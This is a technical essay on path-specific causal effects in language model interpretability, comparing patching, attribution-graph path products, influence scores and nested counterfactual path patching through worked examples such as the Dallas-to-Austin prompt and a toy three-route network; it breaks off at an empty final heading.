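# Path-specific causal effects and the attribution of language model outputs to internal routes

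## Components, routes and patching in a language model

A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect that reaches the outcome along chosen routes. The concept comes from causal inference, the study of how to establish what causes what, where a typical question is how much of a drug's benefit comes through one of its side effects. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how neural networks turn inputs into outputs, now ask the same kind of question about language models. They trace an answer back through the model's components and conclude that it came through a particular chain of them. What would make that conclusion true?

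In the best-known case, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced which others on that prompt. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", led to "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

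Later papers report similar findings in other models. *ADAG* (2026), which presents a tool that describes attribution graphs automatically, points to very similar circuitry in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that the Texas-to-California swap also produces Sacramento in Google's Gemma-3-4B. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), an automated pipeline recovered the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 prompts of this type. Suppressing the recovered features lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it.

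All of this is good evidence that the Texas features matter, but weaker evidence about the chain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out that showing an intervention can change a behaviour falls well short of identifying the mechanism behind it. Lindsey's team concluded that the two-step reasoning in Claude coexists with "shortcut" reasoning, which reaches Austin without the intermediate step. The swap does not show how much of the original answer came through Texas, how much came through the shortcut, and how much needed both.

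*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) draws on David Lewis's account of causation, in which an event E causally depends on an event C if E would occur given C and would not occur without it. A causal chain is then a connected series of causes and effects. The Dallas chain plausibly passes this test, but the test only shows whether a dependence exists, and researchers who score chains also want to measure its size.

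### The transformer as a computation graph

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and process the vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a block of simple artificial neurons), which transforms the information at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

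How these units connect is what matters for routes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the connection in terms of the residual stream, a running sum of vectors. The token's own vector goes in first. Each head and each MLP layer then reads from the sum, computes something, and adds its result back:

final stream = token vector + sum of the outputs of all heads and MLP layers

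The stream does no processing of its own, so Elhage and his co-authors describe it as a communication channel. Whatever a head in the first layer writes to the stream stays available to a head forty layers later, unless a component in between deletes it. Any component can therefore pass information directly to any later component.

A language model can be represented as a graph whose nodes are components, meaning units of the model that a researcher can intervene on. An edge runs from each component to every later component that could read its output. As *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains, an edge exists where one component writes to the stream and a later one reads from it, since components have no other way to affect each other. The edges are linear, and the nonlinear operations, such as the thresholds in an MLP layer, occur inside the nodes. Information flows only forward,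 so the graph is acyclic. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that researchers commonly use heads and MLP layers as the nodes, but some prefer finer units such as single neurons or learned features.

A route is a directed path through this graph from input to output, passing through named components. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used as a standard test case, has about 10^17 routes, before counting token positions. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. At each layer, a route can pass through one head or skip them all (13 options), then pass through the MLP or skip it (two options), which gives 26 options per layer and 26^12 routes in total.

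The contribution of a route is easy to define in a simple transformer that has attention heads but no MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the equations for such models, leaving out the normalisation step that real models apply before each layer. With one layer, the result is a sum with one term for the direct path from the token to the output and one for the path through each head. Once the attention pattern is fixed, a route's contribution is its term in the sum. This does not work with MLP layers, because a nonlinear function of a sum is generally not the sum of the function applied to each part.

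A second consequence of the residual stream is that every component is guaranteed a bypass, which is everything that carries information from the input to the output around that component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The bypass exists because a component adds to the stream without replacing what was already there. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in its layer. Later components read the sum of the component's output and the bypass, and respond nonlinearly to it.

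### Patching

The main experimental tool is patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with its value from another run. It requires a clean input, whose output the researcher wants to explain, and a corrupted input for contrast. In the Dallas case, the corrupted input could be the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The researcher runs the model on the Oakland prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Dallas prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the saved value, and observes the effect on the answer.

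The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching traces only the differences between the two prompts. Dallas and Oakland are in different states, so the method can identify components that handle the state. A component that registers the word "capital" does the same thing in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

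A common measure of the change is the logit difference, here the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. The logits are also close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a component that favours Austin adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference, regardless of the rest of the model. Its effect on a probability depends much more on the starting value. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. However, the logit difference can rise in a corrupted run simply because the patch damaged the model and lowered its confidence in the wrong answer.

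Patching runs in two directions, and much of the later disagreement turns on them.

- *Noising* puts a corrupted value into an otherwise clean run. The noising effect is the resulting loss in output.
- *Denoising* puts a clean value into an otherwise corrupted run. The denoising effect is the resulting gain.

Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small example to show that the two tests can give opposite results. Suppose component C becomes active only if A and B are both active. Noising A switches C off, so A looks essential. Denoising A has no effect because B is still corrupted, so A looks irrelevant. If either A or B is enough to activate C, the results reverse.

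Ordinary patching changes the input to every later component, so it measures a component's combined influence along all the routes that pass through it. To test one route, a researcher has to control which later components receive the patched value, a refinement called path patching.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Patching is an intervention in the precise sense used in causal inference. A structural causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses a deterministic version of this definition for neural networks. The variables are the activations, the functions are the model's computations, and a patch replaces the function for an activation with a constant.

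The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the theory of effects through intermediate variables its current form. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), he considered a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which in turn affects the disease. To find the drug's direct effect, one can hold aspirin intake fixed and vary the drug. The effect through aspirin is harder to isolate, because there is no variable to hold fixed that would shut off the direct link from drug to disease. Pearl's solution was to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as that patient *would have taken* under treatment. The resulting outcome is a nested counterfactual, in which different parts of a system behave as though they had received different inputs. Nobody can observe it directly in a medical trial, because the same patient cannot be both treated and untreated.

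Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this framework to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators in place of aspirin. They observed that the difficulty in the medical case does not arise here, because one can run a model on the same input under any intervention.

Y(x, m) is the output when the input is x and component M is set to m, and M(x) is the value M takes on its own when the input is x. The clean input is written as 1 and the corrupted input as 0.

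- The total effect, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), is the change in output when the input changes from corrupted to clean and everything responds.
- The direct effect, Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), is the change when the input becomes clean but M keeps its corrupted value, so that only the bypass transmits the change.
- The indirect effect, Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), is the change when M alone responds to the clean input.

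The indirect effect in this form is the denoising effect. The noising effect, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), is also an effect through M, measured with the bypass in its clean state. It equals the total effect minus the direct effect. Both have been called the "natural indirect effect". Pearl uses the name for the denoising effect, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention that uses it for the noising effect and calls the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect". The terms "noising" and "denoising" avoid this ambiguity.

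In one example from Vig and colleagues, a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes instead of differences, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Across their experiments, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total, which they found surprising in a nonlinear model.

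### The three-route network

Nothing guarantees that the effects add up, and a network with two components is enough to show it. The input X is 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted, and the rest follows from three rules:

- H1 = X.
- H2 reads z = 3X + H1, and outputs z if z exceeds 3.5 and 0 otherwise.
- The output is Y = H1 + H2.

H2 plays the part of a neuron with a threshold. On the clean input H1 is 1, z is 4, H2 passes on the 4, and Y is 5. On the corrupted input everything is 0. Three routes lead from input to output:

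- r1: X → H1 → Y
- r2: X → H2 → Y
- r3: X → H1 → H2 → Y

Patching each component in each direction gives the following runs.

| Run | H1 | z | H2 | Y | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no patch | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | |
| Clean, H1 set to 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | noising effect 5 |
| Clean, H2 set to 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | noising effect 4 |
| Corrupted, no patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Corrupted, H1 set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | denoising effect 1 |
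| Corrupted, H2 set to 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | denoising effect 4 |

H1 accounts for the whole output when it is noised, but only a fifth of it when it is denoised. Noising H1 lowers z to 3, which is below the threshold, so H2 also goes to 0. Denoising H1 raises z only to 1, so H2 stays at 0. With H1 as the component M, the direct effect is 0, the indirect effect is 1 and the total effect is 5. The remaining 4 is an interaction, which arises only when the signals from X and H1 reach H2 together. H2 scores 4 in both directions, but it lies on both r2 and r3, so patching its output cannot separate the two routes.

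Every number here is exact, and every mechanism is in plain view. How, then, should one credit the 5 to r1, r2 and r3?

The literature contains four views of a route's contribution to the output. On the first, it is a path product, the source activation multiplied by all the edge weights along the route in an attribution graph. On the second, it is a nested counterfactual, the change in output when the clean input acts along that route only. On the third, part of the effect belongs to several routes jointly, and researchers should report that part as an interaction without assigning it to any one of them. On the fourth, the total effect is divided among the routes by a rule fixed in advance, so that the shares always add up to the total.

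## The view that path products in an attribution graph suffice

On this view, the puzzle about crediting routes disappears once we describe the model in the right terms. In a linear system, every reasonable measure of a route's contribution gives the same number, which can be found by multiplication alone. A transformer is not linear, but *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to rewrite what it computes on a single prompt so that its components act on one another linearly. This method produced the attribution graph of the Dallas prompt. Other groups have since adopted it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to a model that processes images as well as text, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) computes edges with the same formula.

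### Building the graph

A transformer is nonlinear in its MLP layers, its attention patterns and the normalisation step before each layer. To handle this, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP layers and freeze the other two.

The replacement is a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP layer using a large set of sparsely active units called features. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The dot product of the encoder vector with the residual stream is the feature's preactivation. The feature's activation equals the preactivation if it exceeds a threshold, and is 0 otherwise. An active feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by the activation, to the residual stream. In the cross-layer version that the team preferred, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output at that layer and at every later one.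 The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The transcoder imitates the MLP layers imperfectly. When the team replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model with its best transcoder, the top prediction stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The team therefore adds error nodes, which supply the difference between each MLP layer's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. An error node is a constant computed for one prompt, and nothing in the graph explains it.

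Freezing is simpler. The method records the attention patterns and normalisation divisors on the prompt in question and treats them as constants. How much an attention head takes from each token position depends nonlinearly on the text, but the head then multiplies what it takes by a fixed matrix, which is a linear operation. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Holding the patterns and divisors constant therefore makes both steps linear, but it leaves unexplained why a head attended where it did.

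Ameisen and colleagues call the result a local replacement model. All of its activations and logits match those of the original model on the prompt they built it for. Its only remaining nonlinearities are the features' thresholds.

The attribution graph is a drawing of this local model. Its nodes are the token embeddings (the vectors that go into the stream first), the active features, the error nodes and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. An edge runs from a source s to a target t, and the number on it is the contribution of s to t:

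contribution of s to t = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source, and w(s→t) is the edge weight, the amount one unit of s adds to the preactivation of t.

To compute the weight, one carries the decoder vector of s through the frozen model to the point where t receives its input, then takes the dot product with the encoder vector of t. The matrix used to carry the vector is a Jacobian, which gives how much each entry of a later vector changes when an entry of an earlier one changes slightly. An ordinary Jacobian would include changes that travel through MLP layers, attention patterns and divisors. Ameisen and colleagues exclude these with stop-gradients, which make the software treat a quantity as constant. Because the gradient stops at the MLP outputs, influence through an MLP layer appears as a path through another feature, not as part of a direct edge.

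The remaining Jacobian is a sum over linear paths. Each path goes from the source's layer to the target's, one layer at a time. At each step it either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through one attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's matrix and the frozen attention weight. A path's term in the sum is the product of its steps. With a cross-layer transcoder, one adds up these sums over every layer the source writes to before the target reads.

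A single edge in an attribution graph combines many routes through the original model. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads per layer, an edge spanning nine layers would sum over 13^9 paths, about 10 billion, before counting token positions. Routes in the graph are therefore coarser than routes through heads and MLP layers, and a path product does not identify which heads carried the effect.

With everything between features now linear, the preactivation of a feature is the sum of its incoming contributions:

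preactivation of t = sum over all sources s of a_s × w(s→t)

Some transcoders also have a constant bias, which adds one more term. The same holds for a logit, which Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, measure relative to the average logit over the vocabulary. The terms add up to the full value, so *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* calls the result "a complete additive explanation" of how earlier representations influence later ones.

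This exactness is an advance on earlier feature graphs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer*, the paper on the open-source library that most outside groups use, that earlier researchers either switched off every feature in turn, which was slow, or used gradient-based estimates, which were fast but less accurate. With the nonlinearities frozen, one backward pass from a target gives the exact weight of every edge into it. The weights are exact only given the frozen quantities, as Hanna and Ameisen say.

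In one of the original examples, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the right initial in the right position. Those features in turn feed features for saying "DAG", which feed the logit. Direct edges also run from the word features to the logit, representing influence that travels through attention heads alone. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by shaping attention patterns, which the graph cannot show.

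### From edges to path products

The rule for combining edges comes from the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1921 began to draw diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects and each arrow carries a coefficient from a linear equation. In *Statistical Methods in Biology* (1931), he stated that any correlation between two variables is the sum of contributions from the paths that connect them, and that each contribution is the product of the coefficients along its path.

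Wright applied path products to data about adopted children. The children's intelligence scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the quality of their home environment and 0.23 with their foster parents' scores. If the foster parents' scores were connected to the child's only through the home, then 0.23 would equal 0.29 times the correlation between the parents' scores and the home. That correlation would be 0.79, a prediction Wright could test against other data. In a comparable group of families raising their own children, it was 0.86. Wright took this as close enough to conclude that the foster parents had no influence except through the home as measured.

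Correlations can also arise from common causes, so only paths that follow the arrows count toward causal effects. Pearl (2017), in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, defines the coefficient on an arrow as the change in the target when the source rises by one unit and everything else is held fixed. In a linear system, this change is the same whatever values the other variables are held at. The total effect of X on Y, per unit of X, is the sum, over all directed paths from X to Y, of the product of the coefficients along each path.

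Applied to an attribution graph, the rule gives the path product. For a route from s through a feature m to t, it is:

path product = a_s × w(s→m) × w(m→t)

An easy mistake is to multiply the numbers drawn on the edges, which are contributions and so already include the activation of the node each edge starts from. Suppose s has activation 2, the weight from s to m is 0.5, the weight from m to t is 3, and m has activation 4 because it also has other inputs. Then s contributes 1 to m and, through m, 3 to t. The numbers on the edges are 1 and 12, and their product is four times too large. Dividing the product by the activation of m corrects this, because it credits s with only its share of what m contributes to t.

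The path product for the route from s through m to t is a path-specific effect. Suppose that s drops from its actual activation, a_s, to 0, that the drop directly affects only m, and that it affects t only through m. The preactivation of m falls by a_s × w(s→m). If the activation of m falls by the same amount, t falls by a_s × w(s→m) × w(m→t), which is the path product. This calculation doesn't depend on the values of any other nodes, so the result is the same whether the rest of the model is in its clean or its corrupted state. Noising and denoising therefore give the same answer, and there is no interaction.

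The condition in that argument is needed because the activation of m follows its preactivation only while m stays above its threshold. Any route longer than a single edge depends on this condition because it passes through at least one feature, whereas a single edge ends at a preactivation. Making path products exact therefore requires freezing the thresholds too, so that every active feature passes on whatever it receives and every inactive feature passes on nothing. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* includes the thresholds in its list of frozen nonlinearities for this reason. The resulting model is linear throughout, so the path products of all routes into a logit, including those that start at error nodes as well as at tokens, add up to that logit, apart from the biases.

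The calculation also assumes a baseline, because it compares the source's activation with zero. Pearl had pointed out in 2001 that any effect must be measured against a reference value. Zero is a natural choice for a feature, since it means that the feature is off, but it is an odder choice for a token embedding, because the zero vector does not correspond to any word. Comparing Dallas with Oakland requires multiplying by the difference between the two embeddings rather than by the Dallas embedding.

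### The three-route network

In the three-route network from the previous section, zero is also the corrupted value, so the comparison is direct. On the clean input, H2 is above its threshold, and its output changes one for one with z. The edge from X to H2 has weight 3, and all other edges have weight 1.

| Route | Path product | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| r1: X → H1 → Y | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1/5 |
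| r2: X → H2 → Y | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 | 3/5 |
| r3: X → H1 → H2 → Y | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1/5 |

The products add up to 5, the whole output. They also separate r2 from r3, which patching H2 could not do. H1 lies on r1 and r3, whose products total 2. Accordingly, in the frozen network, setting H1 to 0 lowers Y from 5 to 3, and setting it to 1 in the corrupted run raises Y from 0 to 2.

The same two experiments gave 5 and 1 in the real network. The frozen network gives the wrong result for both because its H2 stays open no matter how low z falls.

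This view is right for small changes. Lowering H1 by 0.1 reduces the output of both networks by 0.2, and the outputs start to differ only when H1 falls to 0.5 and z reaches the threshold of 3.5. The path product is thus a first-order approximation, accurate near the actual run and unreliable further away. Ameisen and colleagues themselves compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation. In a language model, path products are somewhat worse than a Taylor approximation, because even tiny changes in the stream alter the attention patterns, the divisors and the transcoder's true error, all of which the frozen model holds constant. Path products are correct to first order only for a model in which those quantities stay constant.

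On one reading, none of this is a defect. On the clean input, H2 did pass on 4, of which 3 came from X and 1 from H1, and the path products correctly describe how these contributions added up in that run. A defender can say that this is what people mean when they ask how an answer came about, and that what would have happened without H1 is a different question.

But H2 passed on a signal only because H1 was on, and the account gives no route credit for that. Someone who read r3 = 1 as "the route through H1 and H2 is worth a fifth of the output" would badly mispredict the effect of removing H1.

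Path products also miss the effects of features that are inactive. Lindsey's team found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lead the model to say it cannot answer. Features for well-known people and things suppress these "can't answer" features. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so every path product through them is zero, and the graph omits them by default. Yet the model answers partly because they are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues list this among the method's limitations and suggest looking for such features by comparing pairs of prompts.

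### The influence score

Nobody reads an attribution graph by listing its path products, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges and far more routes. Researchers instead rank nodes, usually by their influence score. This score differs from a sum of path products, although it looks like one and people sometimes treat it as one.

The calculation starts by replacing every contribution with its absolute value. Then one divides each by the total for its target, so that the inputs of every node sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. An entry of A² adds up the strengths of all two-edge paths between a pair of nodes, where the strength of a path is the product of its normalised edges. An entry of A³ does so for three-edge paths, and so on. Adding up paths of every length gives:

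B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series stops by itself, because the graph has no cycles and so no path is longer than the number of nodes. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the row of B that belongs to the output logit. If the graph has several logits, one averages their rows, weighted by the probability of each token.

Researchers have long used sums of this kind to study networks. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a formula Katz published in 1953 to add up direct and indirect attribution between the tokens of a vision-language model.

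A node's influence score is the probability that a random walk backwards through the graph from the output passes through that node. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, chosen with probability equal to its normalised weight. It stops at a token embedding or an error node, since neither has inputs. The entries of A² in the output's row are the probabilities of being at each node after two steps, and likewise for the higher powers. Because the graph has no cycles, the walk can visit a node at most once, so summing that node's probabilities over all steps gives the probability that the walk visits it at all.

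The team's replacement score, one of their quality measures, is the total influence of the token embeddings. It can be read as the probability that the walk ends at a word of the prompt rather than at an error node. The score was 0.61 for one sample graph built with the 10-million-feature transcoder.

In the three-route network, the walker goes from Y to H2 with probability 4/5 and to H1 with probability 1/5. From H2 it goes to X with probability 3/4 and to H1 with probability 1/4. The three complete walks have probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, the same as the shares in the table. They match because, when all contributions are positive and there are no biases, the normalised weight of an edge is the fraction of the target that came from the source. Multiplying these fractions along a route cancels the intermediate activations and leaves the path product divided by the output.

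H1 has an influence of 2/5 and H2 of 4/5. These add up to more than 1 because a walk can pass through both. Even here, where the score matches the path products exactly, it does not equal the effect of patching the real network, because neither noising nor denoising H1 has an effect of 2/5 of the output.

### Contributions that cancel

The influence score also differs from the path products when some contributions are negative. If three inputs contribute 1, +2 and −2, the output is 1. The absolute values sum to 5, so the influence shares are 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. The two inputs with the largest scores could be removed together without changing the output.

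The path products give the right result here, because +2 and −2 sum to 0. The problem comes from taking absolute values. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative values to zero as an alternative, which would discard the −2 and give 1/3, 2/3 and 0.

The scores in this example, 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, correctly rank the effects of single removals, since removing either the +2 or the −2 alone changes the output by 2, and removing the 1 changes it by 1. It is a mistake, however, to add up the scores over a group and call the sum the group's share of the answer, and published work does report such sums. For example, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) measures the fraction of total graph influence that a population of features carries. It defines influence as a signed contribution to the logit but ranks the features by cumulative absolute influence, so readers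 have to check which of the two a given percentage refers to.

Real models show enough cancellation to worry about, though nobody seems to have measured it route by route. *ADAG* notes that features with similar inputs often push the output in opposite directions. When its pipeline used a standard clustering algorithm to sort features from the state-capital task into 16 groups, 14.4% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output examined. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, tested cancellation by intervention in two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Shu picked out groups of units that appeared to oppose the rest in responding to a controlled edit of the prompt. A score without signs would have counted these units as contributors, but weakening their response by 10% on new inputs increased the edit's net effect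 on the output.

### Pruning

The standard pruning procedure uses influence to select which parts of the graph a researcher sees. It sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by its normalised weight times the influence of its target, and keeps the top edges until they account for 98% of the total. Hanna and Ameisen use the same two thresholds, but the worked example in Hanna and colleagues' paper uses 95% for edges. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary. They picked them by hand to keep the important paths and still have a graph that a person can read.

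Pruning with the default settings typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. The number of nodes left depends a good deal on the threshold. For one acronym prompt, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, 80% left 55, and 70% left 27.

Ameisen and colleagues describe the default as reducing "the behavior explained" by only 20%. That is true if explaining means carrying influence, but the surviving nodes need not produce 80% of the logit. In the cancellation example, an 80% threshold applied to the three inputs keeps the +2 and the −2, which cancel, and discards the 1, which accounts for the entire net effect. The resulting graph would show the opposing pair, which is useful to know about, but would omit the source of the answer.

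### Graphs as sources of hypotheses

Proponents can fairly reply to most of this that they never meant the scores as final measurements. Ameisen and colleagues write that attribution graphs provide hypotheses about mechanisms, which researchers must then check by perturbing the original model. In a 2025 review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues agree, and add that a graph is an "execution trace" of one prompt. It can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but not directly how the model adds numbers in general. A graph used to generate hypotheses has to include the important features, but it need not get every feature's share right. For that purpose, a score that counts opposing contributions at full size may be better than one in which they cancel out.

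For example, Hanna and Ameisen gave models from the Qwen-3 family prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". The attribution graphs contained features for the planned word, which fed features for saying "a" or "an". The share of influence passing through the planning features was small, but it tended to be larger when a model correctly chose "an" than when it didn't. For the more common article "a", the pattern was weaker and reversed.

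They then switched the planning features off, which made the models worse at "an", and multiplied the features' activations by five on failed examples, which made the models much better at it. Neither intervention had much effect on "a". When they repeated the interventions with all other features held fixed, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly, the effects shrank considerably, and multiplying the activations hurt about as often as it helped. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that much of the planning features' influence goes through the features for saying "a" or "an".

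That last experiment comes close to testing a route, and it supports the one drawn in the graph, but it does not test the route's score. Hanna and Ameisen compared the influence share between successes and failures, and compared interventions with one another, but did not check whether a route with twice the score had twice the effect.

The distinction matters because interventions do not test all parts of a graph equally. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that when attention is frozen, steering experiments are almost certain to confirm the direct edges, since the edge weights and the experiment depend on the same linear map. If the graph has feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word, then suppressing A will automatically lower B. Whether C and the promotion of the word will also fall remains open, and the path product's accuracy there depends on B and C staying above their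 thresholds.

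## The view that a route's effect is a nested counterfactual

Path products are inaccurate when a component crosses its threshold, because the frozen model has no thresholds. The nested counterfactual view keeps the thresholds and defines a route's effect without multiplying along the route. The effect is the change in output that would follow if this route responded to the changed input while every other route responded to the original input. It is computed by running the real model, so the model doesn't have to be even approximately linear.

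### From direct effects to sets of routes

The idea began in epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, wanted to separate the part of an exposure's effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that does not. They showed that the usual method of adjusting for the intermediate variable can give biased answers. Even a crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate the two parts without special assumptions.

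They defined the parts with nested counterfactuals, as Pearl later did for the drug and the aspirin. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, give the example of smoking, blood pressure and heart attacks. The direct effect of smoking is the effect it would have had on heart attacks if something had blocked its effect on blood pressure. This definition can be stated without coefficients or linear relationships. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, regard this as its main advantage over the older practice of multiplying path coefficients.

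Pearl extended the definition from one intermediate variable to any chosen routes. Isolating a chain of several variables requires changing the inputs each variable receives, because the variables on the chain must all respond and so cannot be held fixed. Pearl's example is a firm that wants to know what a decision would be worth if a competitor never learned of it. The firm cuts the link through which the competitor would learn of the decision and lets it carry on as before, without forcing it to do anything in particular.

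In a neural network, the recipe works as follows. Choose a set of routes, π, and mark the edges that make them up. Then compute the components in order. Along a marked edge, a component reads the value that its source has in this modified run. Along an unmarked edge, it reads the value that the source had in the ordinary corrupted run. The result, Y(π), is the output when the routes in π carry the clean input and all the others carry the corrupted one. Each set of routes then has two effects:

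- denoising effect of π = Y(π) − Y(no routes)
- noising effect of π = Y(all routes) − Y(all routes except π)

Pearl's definition gives the denoising effect when the corrupted input is the reference value, and the noising effect with its sign reversed when the clean input is the reference value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues reserve the term "path-specific effect" for the denoising effect, arguing that it is the only one of the two in which the bypass carries none of the change.

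The two are connected. Steen and Vansteelandt point out that the denoising effect of π and the noising effect of all the *other* routes add up to the total effect. This is true in any model, because Y(π) appears in both and cancels:

[Y(π) − Y(no routes)] + [Y(all routes) − Y(π)] = total effect

Pearl worked through a graph in which X feeds Z and W, Z feeds W and Y, and W feeds Y. This happens to be the wiring of the three-route network, with H1 in the place of Z and H2 in the place of W. He isolated the chain X → Z → W → Y, which corresponds to r3. With 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted, the output is:

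Y(r3) = f_Y( Z(0), W(Z(1), 0) )

The function f_Y computes Y from Z and W. W is computed from the clean value of Z and the corrupted value of X, and Y is computed from that W and the corrupted value of Z, so Z has different values in the two computations.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, coined the term "recanting witness" for a variable in this position and showed that it causes problems for experiments on patients. Their example was AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics. Someone who suspects that AZT and antibiotics interact badly might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Avin and colleagues also proved that every effect defined by rewiring a model in this way corresponds to a counterfactual statement about the original model.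 The rewiring therefore computes something about the system under study rather than describing a different system.

### One copy of the input for each route

Pearl's formula requires a run in which H1 is on for H2 and off for the output. Ordinary patching cannot produce this run because overwriting H1 changes it for every component that reads it.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) solves this by duplicating any component that feeds several others, together with everything upstream of it, until no component feeds more than one other. The graph is then a tree, with one copy of the input for every route. If all the copies receive the clean input, the tree computes exactly what the original model computes. To measure a route's effect, one changes its copy of the input and leaves the others unchanged.

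Take a network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to a residual stream. Its output is f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x. The input x occurs four times in this expression, once for each route, and the tree labels the occurrences separately:

f1( f0(x₃) + x₂ ) + f0(x₁) + x₀

To find out whether f1 uses what f0 writes, one sets x₃ to the corrupted input and keeps the other three clean. The direct contribution of f0 to the output depends on x₁, so it does not change.

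Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe the result as a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect, and it is also slightly more general. Suppose A and B both feed M, and M feeds both C and D, which makes four routes. The tree can select just the routes A–M–C and B–M–D, because each route has its own copy of the input. Marking edges cannot, because the edges in those two routes also form A–M–D and B–M–C.

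Epidemiologists have a similar construction. Robins and Richardson showed that a direct effect that no experiment on the original variables can measure may become the effect of an ordinary intervention in a graph with additional variables. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) extends this to path-specific effects in general. In medicine, however, researchers must find a real intervention that matches each added variable, and Robins and Richardson warn that the match can be implausible. In a neural network, making a copy requires only computation, though the number of copies grows exponentially with depth. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reduce the computation by using the same corrupted input for every corrupted route, so that the software can compute repeated terms once and store them.

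### The three-route network as a tree

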